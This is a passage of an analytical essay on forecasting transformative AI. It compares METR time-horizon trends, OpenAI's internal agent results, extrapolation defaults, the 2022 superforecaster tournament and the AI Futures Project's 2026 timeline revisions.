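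OpenAI's description of its agents sounds much more impressive. *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A few working days are more than a hundred times as long as 12 minutes, but the two claims are compatible because the definition covers only well-defined tasks and doesn't include a success rate.

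A second report titled *Research acceleration*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, is subtitled *The jagged frontier* because the agents' performance is so uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports some of the company's figures. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

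If the 46% and the 12 minutes describe the same agents, the gap between benchmarks and work at OpenAI depends heavily on the success rate chosen. A logistic curve through both points puts the 50% horizon at a little over two hours, about eleven times the 80% horizon, compared with only four to six times on METR's suite. The gap would then be about 15-fold at 50% success, instead of 33-fold at 80%. Agents at work seem to fail unpredictably at short tasks more often than benchmarks suggest, and not only when tasks exceed a certain length.

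### Three objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections from readers. The first is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point. The second is that converting an index into hours magnifies errors, because a fixed error in the index multiplies the horizon. The third is that the human times behind METR's scale could be wrong, but the largest systematic error ErnestScribbler considered changes horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would still leave a 14-fold gap.

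Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. That could help explain the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which use the best model from any developer, but it matters much less for the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which Naam calculated by matching the models. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether its agents have a smaller gap between benchmarks and work. Naam also calls Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence irresponsible.

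The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, could matter a great deal at 80% success. People at work run into missing data, broken systems and ideas that can't succeed. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an AI would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's β of 0.86, that alone would cut the AI's 80% horizon to a fifth. If 19% were impossible, the entire 33-fold gap would disappear.

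But impossible tasks can't easily explain the results on longer tasks. A model with the converted horizon should succeed at about 89% of three-hour tasks, or 72% if 19% of them were impossible. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks of about that length. So the gap is probably real, though its exact size means little.

A constant gap would push forecast dates back without changing the shape of the curve. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 15 months at METR's pace since 2024 and two years and eight months at its long-run pace. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI reports that its researchers are giving agents increasingly complex work. If tasks of the same length became harder, the internal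 horizon would grow more slowly than the agents' ability.

### Tasks without a quick answer

Developers train models on mathematics and code partly because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, which are concentrated in those subjects, and it cautions that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that require judgement.

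Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both skills matter for automating AI research, because someone has to decide what is worth testing long before the results arrive.

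These results show where AI stands, but not how quickly it is improving. A score of zero hides progress just as a perfect score does. In the example with three benchmarks, the hard one rises by less than two percentage points in the first two years, while ability rises by four points. METR would need graded scores, or easier versions of the same tasks, to measure a trend.

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, because skills carry over from other tasks and the usual training methods still work, though more slowly. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. This concession is important because METR's evaluation-design task requires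 something close to research taste.

### The measure a forecast needs

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so forecasting it requires measuring how much of the world's work AI can do. The most useful measure would be the share of all work, weighted by value, that AI completes well enough that nobody has to redo it.

That share can't exceed 100%, so it too must flatten eventually. Its effects need not flatten with it. If AI does a share s of the work at negligible cost and people do the rest, each person's output grows by a factor of

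1/(1 - s)

If output is multiplied by one divided by the share of work left to people, it doubles when AI does half the work, and grows 10-fold at 90% and 100-fold at 99%. The rise from 90% to 99% looks like saturation on a chart of AI's share, yet it multiplies output as much as the first 90 points did. The formula assumes that people still need the same mix of tasks and that the remaining work doesn't get harder, so real gains would probably be smaller. By the same formula, a few tasks that need human judgement could hold back the whole economy.

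No one measures this share directly. Benchmark scores are the weakest proxy because they cover narrow sets of questions and stop being informative near 100%. Ability indices avoid that ceiling, but forecasters can't convert them into amounts of work. Time horizons can be converted, but METR's original suite covers only software tasks of up to 30 hours that a computer can score. METR's judgement tasks test some of what that suite leaves out, but there are only two, with no measured trend, so they can't support a forecast.

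The figures from inside companies come closest because they concern work that someone needed done. But they cover only one unusual occupation, AI research, at two companies over a few months, and nobody has shown how success there translates to nursing, construction or law. For now, a forecaster has to extend a curve on one scale and guess how it converts to another, and a wrong guess can shift the forecast date by years even if the curve is right.

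## What each default implies for the chance of transformative AI soon

The defaults are easier to compare when applied to the same target. A convenient target is a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or a working year. An AI with that horizon would succeed at about half of the software projects that take a skilled person a year.

The calculation uses the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in METR's update of 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon has to grow 50-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings. The table counts these from the date of METR's update.

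| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | July 2028 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, as of January 2026 | November 2028 |
| 196 days | Models since 2019, as of January 2026 | December 2029 |

The last two doubling times come from METR (2026). To reach the target by the end of 2028, the horizon has to double about every four and a half months or faster.

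The date depends less on the starting point than on the pace. Counting from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in April 2026 moves the fast-pace date only two months earlier, to May 2028. The largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, equals 1.2 doublings and would move the date by about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one.

### One target, four defaults

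An exponential trend reaches the target on the dates in the table if it lasts that long. Under the Lindy rule, a trend of age a has an a/(a + x) chance of lasting x more years. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* dates its trend from 2019, so that trend is now about seven and a half years old. A trend dated from the first reasoning models is about two years old.

A trend's age should be counted from when AI began improving at the assumed pace. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend must last another 1.7 years, and a two-year-old trend has a 54% chance of that. Counting from 2019 would raise the chance to 82%, but AI was not improving that fast then. The long-run pace does go back to 2019. It must last another three years and has a 71% chance of doing so.

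For the damped trend, φ applies to the number of doublings per year. At the fast pace, a φ of 0.9 gives a date of November 2028, and a φ of 0.7 gives mid-2030. If φ is 0.6, total future growth is only five doublings, so the forecast levels off at 1,280 hours and never reaches a working year.

That "never" is misleading, though, because φ can also stand for the chance that the trend survives each year. The chance that it lasts the necessary 1.7 years is then 42% if φ is 0.6, 55% if φ is 0.7, and 84% if φ is 0.9.

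If the S-curve's ceiling is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20 doublings above the present level, the chance that it is above the target is 72%. The chance falls to 44% if the range is 0 to 10 doublings and rises to 86% if it is 0 to 40, so the result depends mostly on the assumed range.

The table gives the chance of reaching a working year under each default. If the doubling time is 196 days, none of the defaults reaches a working year by the end of 2028.

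| Default | By end of 2028, doubling every 3.6 months | By end of 2030, doubling every 3.6 months | By end of 2030, doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential trend | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lindy rule | 54% | 54% | 71% |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | 84% | 84% | 73% |
| S-curve, ceiling 0 to 20 doublings away | 68% | 72% | 70% |
| Average of the four | 77% | 77% | 78% |

Under the S-curve, the chance for 2028 is slightly below 72% because growth slows as it nears the ceiling. If the ceiling is only just above a working year, the horizon gets close to the target by 2028 but crosses it later.

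### Which input matters most

Someone who can't choose among the defaults can give each a weight of one quarter and give even odds to the two paces. This gives a 38% chance of reaching a working year by the end of 2028 and a 78% chance by the end of 2030. These weights have no special justification, but they are a useful starting point for changing one input at a time and seeing how the chances change.

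| Change to the mixture | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 78% |
| The horizon certainly doubles every 3.6 months | 77% | 77% |
| The horizon certainly doubles every 196 days | 0% | 78% |
| All the weight on the exponential trend | 50% | 100% |
| All the weight on the Lindy rule | 27% | 63% |
| φ is 0.6 instead of 0.9 | 33% | 66% |
| The ceiling is 0 to 10 doublings away | 34% | 71% |
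| Horizons on real work are 15 times shorter | 0% | 33% |

For 2028, the pace matters far more than the choice of default. Being certain of the fast pace rather than the slow one changes the forecast by 77 percentage points, while switching entirely from the Lindy rule to the exponential trend changes it by only 23. For 2030, the pace hardly matters because either one allows enough time, and the choice of default makes a bigger difference.

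The last row uses the rough 15-fold gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal work at 50% success, derived from the company's figures and Naam's comparison. This gap adds almost four doublings, which moves the date to autumn 2029 at the fast pace and early 2032 at the slow one. So a sceptic who expects the trend to continue but doubts that the benchmark measures real work can end up with a lower forecast than one who accepts the benchmark and expects an S-curve.

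The probabilities of zero are too low, because the mixture allows only two growth rates and the real rate could fall between them. The calculation also assumes every doubling is equally hard, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that this isn't true for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, and nobody has tested it for tasks of several months.

### When a trend breaks but progress continues

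The Lindy and damped figures are based on growth stopping completely when the trend ends, but growth could slow down instead. For example, the fast pace may depend on developers scaling up reinforcement learning, and they can't keep increasing its share of their computing power forever. If that source of growth ran out, the horizon might return to doubling every 196 days.

In that case, the fast trend would have to last only 14 more months for the horizon to reach a working year by the end of 2028. Under the Lindy rule, the chance of that would rise from 54% to 63%. The horizon would reach a working year by the end of 2030 even if growth immediately returned to the slower pace, as long as that pace lasted.

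A forecaster who expects the current trend to end also has to predict how fast growth will be afterwards before concluding that AI will fall short of the target.

### From a year-long task to a transformed world

These percentages are chances of reaching a task length, not chances of transformative AI. Several things could separate the two:

- A 50% success rate may be too low for work in which mistakes are costly or hard to notice.
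- METR's horizon mostly covers software tasks that a computer can score, not work that requires judgement.
- Much of the economy consists of physical work, which an AI that writes software can't do without suitable machines.
- Companies need time to reorganise their work around AI, and laws or customers may require a person to do some of it.

The required horizon is uncertain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) consider a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding. They write that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does.

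AI could also transform the world before its horizon reaches a working year. A large project may consist of many week-long tasks, and teams of AI agents might complete them if they could divide the work and check each other's results.

A forecast of transformative AI therefore needs a second probability. Suppose there is a 38% chance that AI reaches a time horizon of one working year by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance that such an AI would transform the world within two more years. The chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 through this route is then 19%. With a second probability of 10%, it would be 4%, and with 90%, it would be 34%. People who agree about the trend can disagree this much about its consequences, and fitting a curve to time horizons cannot resolve that disagreement.

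### The 2022 tournament

Published forecasts of transformative AI also contain defaults, often in their inputs. An example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting long-term risks and trying to persuade one another. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts in AI, other risks or other fields.

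The institute and Rose Hadshar later put the tournament's forecasts into a model that Epoch AI had released in May 2023. The model uses spending on training, progress in algorithms and a few other inputs to estimate when AI will be transformative. Here "transformative" means that the world economy in one year is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. Epoch AI extrapolated past trends to set the default inputs, and said that the results did not represent its overall view.

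| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Median year of transformative AI, according to the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050, according to the model | 70% | 38% | 49% |

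The ranges aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI's are 80% intervals, while the tournament's come from the forecasters' low and high estimates for particular years. The tournament also asked about algorithms for classifying images, not for language models. Hadshar found that growth in spending contributed most to the difference between the dates, closely followed by progress in algorithms.

The superforecasters in effect damped both trends heavily. Some teams noted that the cost of the largest training runs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years. One wrote that "the days of 'easy money' may be over", and others expected a shortage of text or cheaper computing to hold spending down. One team pointed out that such rapid improvement in algorithms usually reverts to the mean. In the record available to the teams, algorithmic efficiency had doubled about every 16 months,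 or grown 1.7-fold a year, faster than any rate in the superforecasters' range.

Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Spending has since grown much faster than the superforecasters expected. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range.

The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. A supercomputer's cost allows a rough comparison, though it is not the cost of one run. The leading machine of March 2025 cost about $7 billion. If it lasts four years, three months of its use costs about $440 million in hardware alone.

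The superforecasters' figures, though, were for average growth until 2050. At 91% a year, a $60 million training run would cost about $1,300 trillion after 26 years, roughly ten times the size of the world economy. At 11%, it would cost about $900 million. Spending growth has to slow well before 2050, so the superforecasters' main mistake was to expect it to slow immediately.

The superforecasters' inputs also explain only part of their scepticism. With those inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. The corresponding figures for the experts were 65% and 16%. Both groups must have doubted the model itself, or the step from capable AI to extremely fast economic growth, much more than they doubted the trends.

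### How one group's forecast moved during 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times this year and published its reasons. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before counting AI's help with research, they expected it to take longer than that, because their forecast for the inputs was damped, with slowing growth in training compute and in the number of researchers.

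By April the forecast was moving the other way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one.

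The shorter doubling time probably moved the date more than the lower requirement did. With about ten doublings to go, saving a month and a half on each brings the date forward by 15 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace.

In August the group started to rely less on time horizons. It now prefers to estimate the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtract 1 so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the result keeps doubling at a steady rate. This avoids guessing the required horizon, but it still assumes that a trend continues.

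METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecast again in November. Lifland and colleagues took the assessment to mean that AI's help had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. They used several methods to estimate when AI could replace a company's entire research staff.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of AI progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
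| Extend the levels of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up from each point on an ability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's causal model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | Median of February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods behind them are far from independent. None assumes that growth will weaken, and several depend on METR's assessment or on what staff at AI companies say about their own productivity. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or if Anthropic's acceleration was a one-off catch-up, most of these dates would be too early.

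The February 2027 date needs particular caution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the causal model had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be sped up this much by November. The forecasters kept the rare runs that matched, in which AI also improves very quickly afterwards. When they required the runs to also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later. They are still investigating why the model was wrong.

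The group's forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the research staff during 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the group strongly recommends one. The estimates would be lower for anyone who thinks governments or companies may impose a slowdown.

A METR researcher has published a simplified version of the same causal model, according to METR's progress report for early 2026. The simplified version forecasts when AI research will be almost fully automated, so even if it's accurate, a forecaster still has to estimate how soon the rest of the economy would change.

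### Twenty per cent or more than fifty

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently moved towards the AI Futures Project's view. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. The main reasons are AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and the belief that automated AI research would fit a great deal of progress into a single year.

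Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil mainly disagree about whether better software can keep improving AI when computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot once AI research is fully automated. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to expect the feedback to continue for many orders of magnitude before it fades. In the simple feedback model, they disagree about whether b stays above zero when compute stops growing.

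Erdil's two figures suggest that the yearly chance falls after 2028. A 20% chance by the end of 2028 is about 10% a year, but reaching an even chance by 2040 takes only about 4% a year after that. The comparison is rough because an intelligence explosion and full automation are different events. Still, it fits the view that the next few years are unusually promising, and that if transformative AI doesn't arrive in that time, it will probably take much longer.

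| Forecast | What it predicts | Chance or date | What it assumes about growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' inputs, 2022 | World economy more than 15% above any earlier year | Median of 2065 | Spending and algorithms slow at once |
| Epoch AI's default inputs, 2023 | The same | Median of 2036 | Past trends in the inputs continue |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | The recent acceleration lasts or increases |
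| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Automated research speeds up progress |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI better than any expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | The feedback probably fizzles out |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | The same |

Some of these forecasts will soon be testable. By the end of 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. If AI companies still need their human researchers then, the AI Futures Project's central forecast will have been too early, though a miss of a few months would be weak evidence against the longer trend. Erdil's 20% is harder to test, because even if the figure is exactly right, there is an 80% chance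 that nothing dramatic happens before 2029.
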